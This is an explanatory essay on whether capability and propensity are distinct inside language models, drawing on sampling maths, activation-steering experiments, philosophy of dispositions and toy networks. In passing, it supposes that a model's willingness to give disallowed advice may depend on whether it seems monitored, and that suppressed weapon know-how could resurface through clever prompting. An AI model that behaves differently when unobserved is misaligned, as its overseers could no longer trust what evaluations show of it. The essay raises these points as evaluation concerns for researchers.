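# Are capability and propensity separate things inside a neural network?

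## How one set of weights produces everything a model does

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. Researchers who evaluate AI have long concentrated on capabilities, but interest in propensities is growing. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the sources that recommend attention to them.

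Most language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write good French. If a user asks one in English how tides work, it answers in English, and it switches to French only when the user asks for French or writes in it. The model has the capability to write French throughout, but almost no propensity to do so unprompted. However, Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) note in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* that even state-of-the-art models can drift into English or another well-documented language after an explicit request for a different one, especially in long texts.

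Predicting what a system will do usually requires knowing both its capabilities and its propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that can find the best way to assign staff to tasks, but has a bias about age or gender that leads it to make unfair or wasteful assignments. A test of its planning ability on cases where age and gender play no part would miss this bias.

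Yet the ability and the bias belong to the same neural network, whose behaviour depends on one long list of numbers. The distinction between capability and propensity may match some division inside that network, or it may only give people two ways of describing the same thing. Finding out which is true requires some account of how the network turns a question into a reply.

### From a prompt to an output

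A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight. Training sets the weights, and together with the architecture (the plan of what feeds into what) they determine how the network responds to any input. Researchers write θ for the whole set of weights. A large model has many billions of them, and they are the same for every user and prompt.

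Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, set out the steps. A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens. The network takes the list of tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier continuations. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

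p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only two tokens are in the running: "The", which would open an English answer, with a score of 3, and "Les", which would open a French one, with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. At 0.5 they are 0.98 and 0.02, and at 2 they are 0.73 and 0.27. The weights and the scores are identical in all these cases.

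Next comes sampling, the step that picks one token. Some sampling rules always take the most probable token, and others draw at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token goes on the end of the list and the network runs again, one token at a time, until the answer is complete. The probability that a model with weights θ gives the whole answer y = y₁ … yₙ to the prompt x is therefore a product:

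p(y | x, θ) = p(y₁ | x, θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁, θ) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, θ)

These probabilities, across all possible answers, make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. Each answer a user sees is one sample from that distribution, so the same question can get a different answer the next day even though the model hasn't changed.

The boundary between a model and its surroundings is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and architecture alone, and treat the tokenizer, the temperature, the sampling rule and any instructions that a company inserts before the user's first message as background conditions. This convention suits an inquiry into mechanisms because it separates changes in the conditions from changes in θ. The formula above omits the background conditions and assumes that they stay fixed.

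### What training changes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes how developers produce a model's weights, starting with pretraining. The network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Given a question, a base model may well continue with several more questions, as an exam paper would.

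Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner. In supervised fine-tuning, developers again train the model to predict text, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and changes only the student's weights.

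Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation all work by changing weights, and they usually change the same ones. Engineers sometimes train a small added set of weights instead, but they do this to save computing power, not to separate habits from skills. Nobody reserves one part of the network for knowledge of French and another for the habit of answering in English. The training algorithm changes whichever weights improve the score. If a trained network does keep capability and propensity separate, the separation arose during training without anyone designing it.

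Prompting, such as adding "answer in French", changes the input x but not the weights θ. A reasoning model also leaves θ unchanged when it writes a chain of thought before answering. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for later tokens, which lets the model solve harder problems with the same weights.

### Looking inside the network

Weights stay fixed from prompt to prompt, but the numbers that flow through the network do not. These passing values are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describe how activations build up in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. For each token the network keeps a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to the list:

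h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (MLP output of layer ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network uses the list to compute its scores for the next token.

In a small model the list may hold about two thousand numbers, so it marks a point in a space of two thousand dimensions. It is hard to tell what that point means from single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions in this space along which some feature or behaviour varies, such as the language of the text. To find how far an activation h lies along a direction d, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Many features seem to lie along directions, but others have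 a more complicated shape, and Barez and colleagues regard this linear description as an approximation that holds in some settings.

One of the two basic tools of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, is the probe, which reads a feature out of a network's activations. Researchers record activations for many texts whose labels they know, then train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation. Michaelov and colleagues fit probes at each layer they study, so that an activation yields a probability for each language. A probe that predicts well on new texts shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though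 the pond does nothing with the word.

To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers intervene. They change an activation while the model is running, hold the weights fixed, and see what happens to the output. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, did this for the choice of language in two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. He collected activations for 20,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in English and Chinese, and looked, layer by layer, for the direction that best separated the two languages. Then he gave the model English prompts and pushed its activations along that direction:

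h′ = h + α Δ d

where Δ is the average distance between the two languages along d, and α sets how hard the push is. Left alone, the Qwen model produced no Chinese at all in reply to English prompts. With a push at layer 18 of 24, Chinese characters made up 99.4% of the output. A push of the same size in a random direction brought the figure only to 2.7%, so the effect does not come from mere disturbance. English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, gave similar results.

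Srivastav also ran the reverse experiment, removing the activations' component along the direction. On Chinese prompts, the Qwen model's output was normally 89% Chinese characters. Removing the component at the last layer cut this to 17.6%, and the output became mostly English. Removing it in the early and middle layers made no difference. That null result is hard to interpret because a network may hold the same information in more than one place, as Barez and colleagues point out about such experiments in general.

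The steering experiments establish that the direction influences which language the model writes in, but they give less assurance that steering changes nothing else. Text can be in the right language and still be nonsense, so Michaelov and colleagues score generated text separately for being in the right language, being well formed and fitting its context. Srivastav reports that steering at well-chosen layers gave fluent text with the meaning intact, and in one case turned a refusal in Spanish into a refusal in English. His samples are more mixed. One English prompt quoted a professor of medicine on diabetes research. The unsteered reply discussed the professor's statement, but the reply steered into Spanish asked what the user's query was about. In the Llama model, random pushes at late layers also shifted the language somewhat.

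### The puzzle

To make the French example more exact, let F be the set of all fluent French answers to the question about tides. Let x₁ be the question in English, and x₂ the same question with a request for French added. The probability of a French answer is the sum of p(y | x, θ) over every y in F. For a typical assistant, that sum is near 0 at x₁ and near 1 at x₂. The value at x₂ is evidence of a capability and the value at x₁ is evidence about a propensity, but both come from the same function with the same θ, evaluated at different prompts. Proper definitions of capability and propensity also have to specify which prompts count and how many to include.

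Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in general terms in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They write both capabilities and propensities as p(v | π, θ), where v is a kind of behaviour, π stands for features of the situation, and θ stands for the relevant properties of the system. In their account, capabilities and propensities differ in which features of the situation affect the probability of the behaviour. They add that an evaluator can measure either one without knowing the mechanism behind it. This helps evaluators but does not explain the mechanism.

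Once the prompt and the background conditions are fixed, the output distribution depends only on θ and the architecture. The same weights make the model able to write French and make it answer in English. The capability and the propensity may still involve different parts of the mechanism, with some parts producing French and others governing when it appears. A correct description of the network would then have to mention both. Or there may be one mechanism that responds differently to different prompts, in which case the distinction between "can" and "tends to" exists only in the minds of the people who study the model.

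Testing from the outside cannot decide between these on its own, because two networks with identical outputs may compute them in quite different ways. Writing out θ in full would not help much either. Millière and Buckner observe that a complete mathematical description of a network would still not explain why it behaves as it does in a given case. Interventions test the network's internals, but their results also need interpretation. When Srivastav removed the language direction and the Chinese gave way to English, the model may have lost a tendency to write Chinese, or something it needs in order to write Chinese at all. Either loss would reduce the share of Chinese characters.

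If capability and propensity are separate inside the network, training might change one and leave the other alone. A developer could train a model until it never answers in French, find no French in any test, and have a model that can still write it. That would hardly matter for French, but if the training had targeted instructions for making a weapon, the dangerous knowledge would still be in the weights, and a clever prompt or a little further training might bring it out.

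## Capability and propensity as two properties of the same weights

A capability is something a model would reliably succeed at under some suitable conditions. A propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way across ordinary conditions of use. Both definitions need to be more precise, because "suitable" might include conditions that do the task for the model, and what counts as "ordinary" depends on who is using the model and for what.

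### Trying and succeeding

Most evaluators work with an idea of capability that Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis. To test whether a model can do X, an evaluator chooses some queries, such as pairs of two-digit numbers to add, and a rule for what counts as success. The evaluator also fixes the background conditions, including the wording that turns each query into a prompt. On this analysis, the model can do X if it reliably succeeds across the queries under at least one set of background conditions.

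Requiring reliability rules out luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any answer a language model produces, but nobody would say it can do arithmetic. The words "at least one" allow for failure under bad conditions. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may do badly in poor light without losing the skill, and a clumsy prompt may likewise hide a model's skill.

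Under the orthodox analysis, success by coincidence can count as capability. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model replies 57, which is correct, but it has not added anything. The same is true if the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to output 57. The orthodox analysis requires success across many queries, so a single lucky 57 would not satisfy it. But a prompt template could write the correct sum into every prompt and tell the model to repeat it. The model would then answer almost perfectly, and its copying would count as addition under the orthodox analysis.

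Harding and Sharadin take their remedy from the philosophy of human ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the traditional conditional analysis, on which a person has the ability to do something if she would do it if she tried. In Harding and Sharadin's adaptation, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the queries whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X.

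The phrase "directed at X" stands in for "trying to do X" and does not imply that the model has intentions or a will. Harding and Sharadin propose a test for it that uses only behaviour. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the query changes in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when only the wording changes. For example, a model that is adding should change its answer from 57 to 58 if the user replaces 23 with 24, but keep it at 57 if the user replaces "+" with "plus". The model that follows the order to output 57 fails when the number changes, and the model that picks at random fails when the wording changes. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and scores the rest. An attempt can still be wrong, because the test checks only whether the output responds to the right changes in the query.

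The test does not work everywhere. Almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so for translation there may be no harmless changes to make. The test also cannot distinguish between two internal processes that give identical outputs under all conditions. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators may then have to look inside the model, in which case a claim about capability is partly a claim about the mechanism.

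Separating trying from succeeding also gives propensity a place. Leaving accidental successes aside, the probability that a model does X on a given prompt is a product:

p(does X) = p(tries X) × p(succeeds at X | tries X)

Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators sometimes report the propensity to try as well as the capability. In their view, putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps get the model to try the right task, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success once it tries. They also think training on human preferences mostly makes a model less likely to try harmful tasks, without changing its chance of success when it does try.

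Harding and Sharadin's account has difficulty with a model trained so well that no prompt gets it to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that this model would succeed if it tried, yet Harding and Sharadin expect people to say that the training removed the ability. Keith Lehrer illustrates the same problem with a man who has a pathological aversion to red sweets. The man would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to. One repair is to add that a model is capable of X only if some action leading to X is practically available to it. Harding and Sharadin propose to measure availability by the probability that the model performs the action, but that probability is itself a fact about what the model tends to do. On the repaired analysis, a model with no propensity towards X under any prompt therefore has no capability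 for X either.

In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, the philosopher Vetter raises a different objection to linking ability with trying. A gifted poet may try for days to write and produce nothing, and then a poem comes to her while she washes the dishes. She is able to write poems, although trying does not produce them. A base model could resemble her if it translated well when continuing a bilingual document but badly when a user asked for a translation. The version for models handles such cases better than the version for people because it requires no prior decision and allows any background conditions, including the bilingual document.

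### Demands, incentives and ideal bands

Voudouris and colleagues class both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, and write both as p(v | π, θ). A disposition is a stable property that shows only under certain conditions, as a glass's fragility does when something strikes it. A capability is a disposition whose probability of showing varies with the demands of the task, while a propensity is one whose probability varies with the incentives.

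In their arithmetic example, the behaviour v is a correct final answer, and π describes the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. An evaluator holds the model fixed, varies these features and plots how often the answer is right. The whole curve measures the capability, which a single score on a mixed set of problems can't do because it hides which demands caused the failures. For a propensity, v might be giving advice that the developer has disallowed, and π would describe how well the user justifies the request, how urgent the need seems, and whether anything suggests that someone is monitoring the conversation. These features don't change how hard the advice is to write, but they may change whether the model gives it.

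Demands mostly affect whether a model succeeds once it tries, and incentives mostly affect whether it tries. Some features could do both. For example, translating a whole novel is harder than translating a sentence, and being asked to do it might also make a model more likely to offer a summary instead. Voudouris and colleagues treat the two kinds of features as conceptually independent, but acknowledge that other features, such as time to deliberate and access to tools, may need further categories. They are classifying features of situations, which does not imply that anything in θ is divided the same way.

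Romero-Alvarado and colleagues separate the two by the shape of a curve. For capability they use a standard formula from educational testing. If a test-taker has ability c and a question has difficulty b, then

P(success) = σ(a(c − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and a sets how sharply the odds change. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a = 1, two more units of ability raise it to 88%. Extra ability never hurts.

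Too much of a propensity can hurt as badly as too little. For a model with propensity t, each question has a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(t − l)) × σ(a′(u − t))

The constant A and the slope a′ depend on the width of the band between l and u. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues choose them so that the chance of success reaches 1 in the middle of the band and is roughly 0.5 at each limit. In their example, a model that prefers red or blue has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red makes the model pick the wrong pot, so the band is narrow. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

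As the upper limit u goes to infinity, the factor containing it goes to 1, leaving the formula for capability. Mathematically, a capability is a propensity that a model cannot have too much of. The difference depends on whether excess hurts performance on the task. The formulas would apply equally well to networks with very different internal structures.

To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that mistakes would reflect propensity and not a lack of skill. A language model, GPT-4.1, estimated each question's band. The researchers then gave twelve models system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that pushed each propensity to one of seven levels. The measured propensity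 usually tracked the prompted level, with a correlation of 0.9 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. There were exceptions, such as a Nemotron model whose sociability hardly tracked the instructions (0.12).

They also asked whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, so that a habit of answering regardless would produce wrong answers. One statistical predictor used only ratings of each question on 18 capability demands, and another also used the question's rating for answering beyond one's knowledge. Both were scored by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Adding the propensity rating raised average scores by just under 0.02, from 0.673 to 0.689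 for models with a neutral prompt.

On six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not trained on, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. When the test and training questions came from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which chance could easily explain. Propensity information therefore adds a little to capability information on tasks like these. The propensity information also consisted of ratings of the questions. The result supports describing models in two ways, but has little bearing on whether they contain two kinds of part.

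### Two summaries of one table

A made-up case shows how capability and propensity can differ greatly when a single set of probabilities determines both. Suppose a model's behaviour with respect to translation comes down to two rows:

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Chance of a correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a translation | 1% | 98% |
| Does not ask for one | 99% | 2% |

The capability is the best the model does under suitable conditions, 98%. The propensity is its average over the prompts it ordinarily gets:

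0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0296

or about 3%. Two-thirds of the translations are ones that nobody asked for, because prompts of that kind are so much more common.

The two numbers can change separately. If a company sells the same model as a translation tool and half its prompts ask for translations, the average rises to 50% with no change to the weights, while the best case stays at 98%. If further training instead cuts unrequested translations from 2% to 0.1%, the average falls from 3.0% to 1.1% and the best case is still 98%. Training that halved the success rate on requests, from 98% to 49%, would halve the capability but lower the average only from 3.0% to 2.5%.

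The average of a list can fall while its maximum stays the same, whatever produced the list. Likewise, a network's propensity can fall while its capability does not, so this result alone doesn't show that the network has a separate part for each.

Philosophical analyses of dispositions and abilities have much the same structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Manley and Wasserman hold that a thing has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of cases. Jaster's account of ability, described in the same encyclopedia's entry on that subject, also uses a proportion, but counts only the situations in which the person intends to act. A standard difficulty is how to compare proportions when there are infinitely many possible cases. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has only finitely many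 possible prompts, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### The argument from shared ground

If one table yields both numbers, and one set of weights yields the table, it is tempting to conclude that there is no division in the network to find. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every capability and every propensity has a ground, some property of the model that combines with the prompt to produce the behaviour.
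2. Once the architecture and background conditions are fixed, the ground of a model's capabilities is θ.
3. The ground of its propensities is also θ.
4. If two dispositions have the same ground, nothing in the thing itself divides them.
5. Therefore nothing in the network divides capability from propensity.

Few people would deny the first premise in the case of neural networks. Voudouris and colleagues treat a causal basis as a minimal requirement for any disposition. The philosopher David Lewis included a similar requirement in his analysis of dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a live electrical wire. The wire has some property of its own, such as having free electrons, that together with the touch of a conductor would make current flow. Some metaphysicians think that certain properties are dispositional by nature. Even if they are right about electric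 charge, a network's ability to write French is not basic in that way, because it depends on the weights.

Examples from physics also support the fourth premise. An electron is disposed to undergo a different force at each distance from another charge. Its charge grounds all of these endlessly many dispositions, and nobody thinks it has a separate part for each one. Similarly, the same free electrons in copper carry both electric current and most of the heat that flows through the metal. If capability and propensity are related in this way, the argument succeeds.

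Other everyday cases go against it. A car's physical make-up as a whole grounds both its top speed and its tendency to pull to the left. But the top speed depends mainly on the engine, while the pull depends mainly on the wheels, and a mechanic can fix the pull without touching the engine. Vetter observes that someone may be able to steal without being a kleptomaniac, and that people have many dispositions, such as getting angry when provoked, that nobody would call abilities. A person's body and brain ground both a talent for picking pockets and a reluctance to do it, but it does not follow that the talent and the reluctance are one trait.

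The argument uses "ground" in two senses. If the ground is everything in the thing that contributes to the behaviour, then θ grounds both capability and propensity, but the car is a counterexample to the fourth premise. If the ground is the particular feature responsible for the behaviour, the fourth premise is much more plausible, but the second and third lack support. In Lewis's analysis of the live wire, the ground is the wire's free electrons, not its whole physical state. θ, by contrast, is all of a network's billions of weights, and any one behaviour may depend on some of them far more than on others.

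Two imaginary networks could both produce the translation table above but work differently inside. The first has one part that decides whether to translate and another that translates. The deciding part chooses translation every time a user asks and about 2% of the time otherwise, and the translating part is right 98% of the time. The second network has two unconnected routines, one for requests and one for all other prompts, which produce correct translations 98% and 2% of the time. If damage halves the accuracy of the first network's translating part, success falls in both rows of the table, to 49% and 1%. If the same damage hits the second network's routine for requests, success falls to 49% on requests but stays at 2% on other prompts. The statement "θ grounds both the capability and the propensity" is true of both networks, so we can't use it to determine which kind a real model is.

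Capability and propensity could also be separate without depending on different sets of weights. The same weights might contribute to both, while separate directions in the activations carry the decision to translate and the content of the translation. The argument that both are properties of the same weights θ rules out the idea that a model's habits are stored outside the weights that give it its skills, but leaves open how the computation inside θ is organised.

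### How far a propensity belongs to the weights

The third premise assumes that a model's propensities belong to its weights. Prompts can also change how a model behaves, which gives reason to question that assumption. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) provides data on this by combining five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) with five persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). Each of the 25 pairs answered open-ended questions without being given the judging criteria, and the pairs also judged one another's answers against a written account of kindness.

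To combine the verdicts, Chang and colleagues gave more weight to judges that scored well themselves, on the assumption that kinder models are better judges of kindness. If T_ij measures how strongly judge i favours the answers of pair j, the score of pair j is

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

They then estimated that 21% of the variation in these scores came from the model and 79% from the persona. They conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. Going by the same figures, though, most of a model's measured kindness seems to come from a few lines of instructions.

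The calculation behind the 79% makes that reading too simple. Chang and colleagues split the variance into two terms:

Var(score) = Var(average score of each model) + average of Var(scores within each model)

The published split attributes the within-model term entirely to the persona, but this term also includes differences in how the models respond to the same persona. Suppose a persona raises one model's score from 1 to 3 and lowers another's from 3 to 1. Both models average 2, so the formula assigns all of the variance to the persona and none to the model. Yet the persona has no consistent effect, and its effect on each model depends on that model's weights. We can't tell from the published split how much of the 79% is of this kind. The models' share would also have been larger if the five personas had differed less.

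A persona's effect would depend on the weights even if it were the same in every model. Telling a network with random weights to be empathetic, for example, would not make it kinder. The weights determine a tendency for each prompt, and the tendency under the neutral persona is one of these.

Philosophers face a similar choice in describing a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many say that the glass still has the disposition to break when struck and that the packing merely masks it. Others say that the wrapped glass has lost that disposition and has only the disposition to break when struck without its packing. A model prompted with an empathetic persona can be described in the same two ways. Its usual propensities may be masked, or it may have different ones while the prompt is there. Either way, a statement of its propensity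 has to specify the prompt, or the mix of prompts averaged over. A model has a capability if it does well under at least one set of conditions, so it keeps that capability even when a persona makes it perform worse.

Changing a model's weights can also shift its propensity about as much as adding a prompt does. Chang and colleagues compared three versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale of how loving its answers were. The ordinary version scored 1426, and it scored 1579 when its prompt included a written description of a loving character. A version that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same description scored 1573 without that prompt.

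## What would count as a real division in the mechanism

In the *Phaedrus*, Plato recommends dividing things along their natural joints and not hacking at them "like a clumsy butcher" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*). Philosophers use this as a metaphor for classifications that match the world. A cook who cuts a chicken leg at the knee separates two bones that were already distinct. A cut through the middle of the thigh also gives two pieces, but the cook created the boundary between them. If there is a natural joint between capability and propensity, a correct description of the network's mechanism has to distinguish them.

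*Plato's joints*, an essay that looks at animal joints as a butcher and as a biologist would, argues that the body has no single natural division into skeletal parts. Likewise, there may be more than one correct way to divide a network, and a division between capability and propensity need not be the only one or the most important.

Modern philosophers discuss this question in terms of natural kinds, the real groupings that a good classification picks out. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts dogs and hurricanes with "round and green things". Anyone who learns that an animal is a dog can predict many of its other properties, because a dog's properties are causally connected. Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls are round and green, but knowing this doesn't help us predict their other properties. Kinds can still depend on human convention. Marriage is a convention, but in many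 societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy and political views, which aren't part of the definition.

Khalidi applies the same standard to psychology. If "intelligence" means only whatever an IQ test measures, the concept is empty, and a real one needs further properties that the test does not measure. Likewise, if capability is defined as a model's best performance and propensity as its average behaviour, the division is real only if propensities in general share some further property. They might all depend on particular layers, for example, or shift with a little training that leaves capabilities unchanged. Showing that one propensity is separate from one capability would not establish this, just as fixing a car's pull to the left without touching the engine doesn't show that cars have one system for tendencies and another for abilities.

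### Parts that interact weakly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it. In a clock, the parts are gears, the activity is turning, and the organisation is which gears mesh with which. What belongs to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon, and the philosopher Carl Craver argues that people's interests therefore help set its boundaries.

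This definition leaves open how separate the parts must be. Stuart Glennan once required that a part could in principle be removed from the mechanism and studied elsewhere. James Woodward required only that the rule governing each part could change while the rules for the other parts stayed the same. Woodward's condition is easier to test in a neural network, because a researcher can alter one part while the rest keeps running.

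Separateness can also be a matter of degree. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well but imperfectly insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The temperature at first varies widely between cubicles. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon writes r_ij for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. This rate is large if the cubicles share a partition within a room, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they share no wall.

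Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track it. Similarly, in a network with a nearly decomposable control for French, the parts that write French would work in much the same way whatever had switched them on, and would need to receive little more than an "on" signal.

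A transformer's design has no equivalent of the walls, since any part can in principle influence any later part. A trained network is nearly decomposable only if training left most of these possible influences weak.

### Three strengths of the claim

One way capability and propensity could be separate is by depending on different components. For example, some neurons would produce French, and others would control how often the model uses it. To support this, a researcher would have to damage each group in turn and find that only that group's function suffered. The components in each group should also influence one another much more than they influence the other group.

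A weaker claim is that the same components carry both capability and propensity, but in separate directions or roles. A telephone line can carry a voice call and an internet connection at once over the same wire, in different frequency bands, and a filter can remove either one. Evidence for this in a network would be a direction that, across many prompts, changes whether the model does something but not how well it does it. Researchers have looked for such directions for refusal and for character traits. The language direction that Srivastav found is also a candidate, although some of the steered replies strayed from the prompt.

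"Capability" and "propensity" could also be two summaries of one mechanism, like the maximum and the average of a list. The main evidence for this would be that every intervention that changed one also changed the other, by about as much as we would expect from a single mechanism. But researchers might fail to separate two things only because their tools were too imprecise. To make a stronger case, they would need to explain the mechanism in enough detail to correctly predict the effects of new interventions without using the distinction.

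One of these claims may be true of French and another of refusing dangerous requests, even in the same model.

### Three networks with the same replies

Suppose three tiny networks receive only two questions, which ask for the capitals of France and Italy. They can reply "Paris", "Rome" or "I can't say". For both questions, all three give each city a score of 0 and "I can't say" a score of 5, so at a temperature of 1 they decline to answer 98.7% of the time.

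The *gated* network has two units. The answer unit c is +1 for France and −1 for Italy, and the gate unit g is 1 for both questions. The scores are:

- Paris: 5c(1 − g)
- Rome: −5c(1 − g)
- "I can't say": 5g

Because g is 1, the factor (1 − g) is 0 and the answer never reaches the output.

The *empty* network has a gate unit but no answer unit. It always gives "I can't say" a score of 5g and both cities a score of 0, because it never stored which capital belongs to which country.

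The *blended* network has two units, u and v. For France u is 2 and v is 0, and for Italy u is 0 and v is 2. It computes the same scores as the gated network, with

g = (u + v)/2 and c = (u − v)/2

so that both units contribute to the gate and to the answer.

No amount of questioning can tell the three apart, because they give every reply the same probability. On the orthodox analysis of capability, none of them can name a capital, since none does so reliably under any conditions. Yet the gated and blended networks both contain the answers. Interventions on the units reveal the difference:

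| Intervention | Gated | Empty | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Declines, 98.7% | Declines, 98.7% | Declines, 98.7% |
| Set every unit that contributes to g to zero | Correct capital, 99.3% | All replies equally likely | All replies equally likely |
| Lower g by 1 and leave c alone | Correct capital, 99.3% | All replies equally likely | Correct capital, 99.3% |

In the blended network, switching off u and v opens the gate but also destroys the answer. A researcher who only switched units off would therefore wrongly conclude that this network, like the empty one, had never stored the answers. Millière and Buckner give the principle behind such tests: X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Setting a unit to zero in the blended network doesn't keep everything else fixed.

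Lowering only the gate requires subtracting 1 from both u and v. For France, this moves the pair from (2, 0) to (1, −1), which makes g = 0 and c = 1, and the network answers "Paris". For Italy, it moves the pair from (0, 2) to (−1, 1), and the network answers "Rome". The same subtraction produces a different and correct answer to each question, so the answers must have come from the network. An intervention that just raised the score for "Paris" would make the empty network answer "Paris" too.

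The gate and the answer are separate components in the gated network but only separate directions in the blended network. Opening a gate in a real network and finding no answer would be less conclusive than it is here, because a second gate might still be closed.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem, since they cannot take a brain apart to see which functions share a mechanism. One of their main tools is the double dissociation, which Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, traces to Hans-Lukas Teuber in 1955. In a double dissociation, one patient performs normally on task I and badly on task II, while another shows the reverse.

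Two patients with memory problems gave an early example. After surgery on his temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The dominant theory of the 1960s held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. This could explain HM but not KF, and the two cases moved opinion towards a model with more than one route into long-term memory.

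HM alone would have been weaker evidence, because when two tasks use the same mechanism, damage to it may spoil the harder task and spare the easier one. Training that stops a model from translating unprompted, while it still translates well on request, likewise shows only a one-way dissociation. The reverse would be an intervention that left the model attempting as many translations as before but doing them badly. Evaluators would have to score attempts and success separately, because the number of correct translations would fall in both cases.

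Even opposite dissociations can come from one system. Suppose a slightly damaged system scores 90% on task I and 60% on task II, and a badly damaged one scores 20% and 40%. The first does better on task I than on task II, and the second does the reverse. This could happen because performance on task I withstands light damage and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. Davies explains that a crossover between patients, where one does better than the other on task I but worse on task II, rules this out. The example has no crossover because the slightly damaged system does better on both tasks.

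David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) raises a more serious objection. Plaut examined a small neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings and had no separable components. He found that damage could produce a double dissociation between concrete words, such as names of objects, and abstract ones. Human patients show the same pattern. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites two whose scores pass the crossover test: one read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

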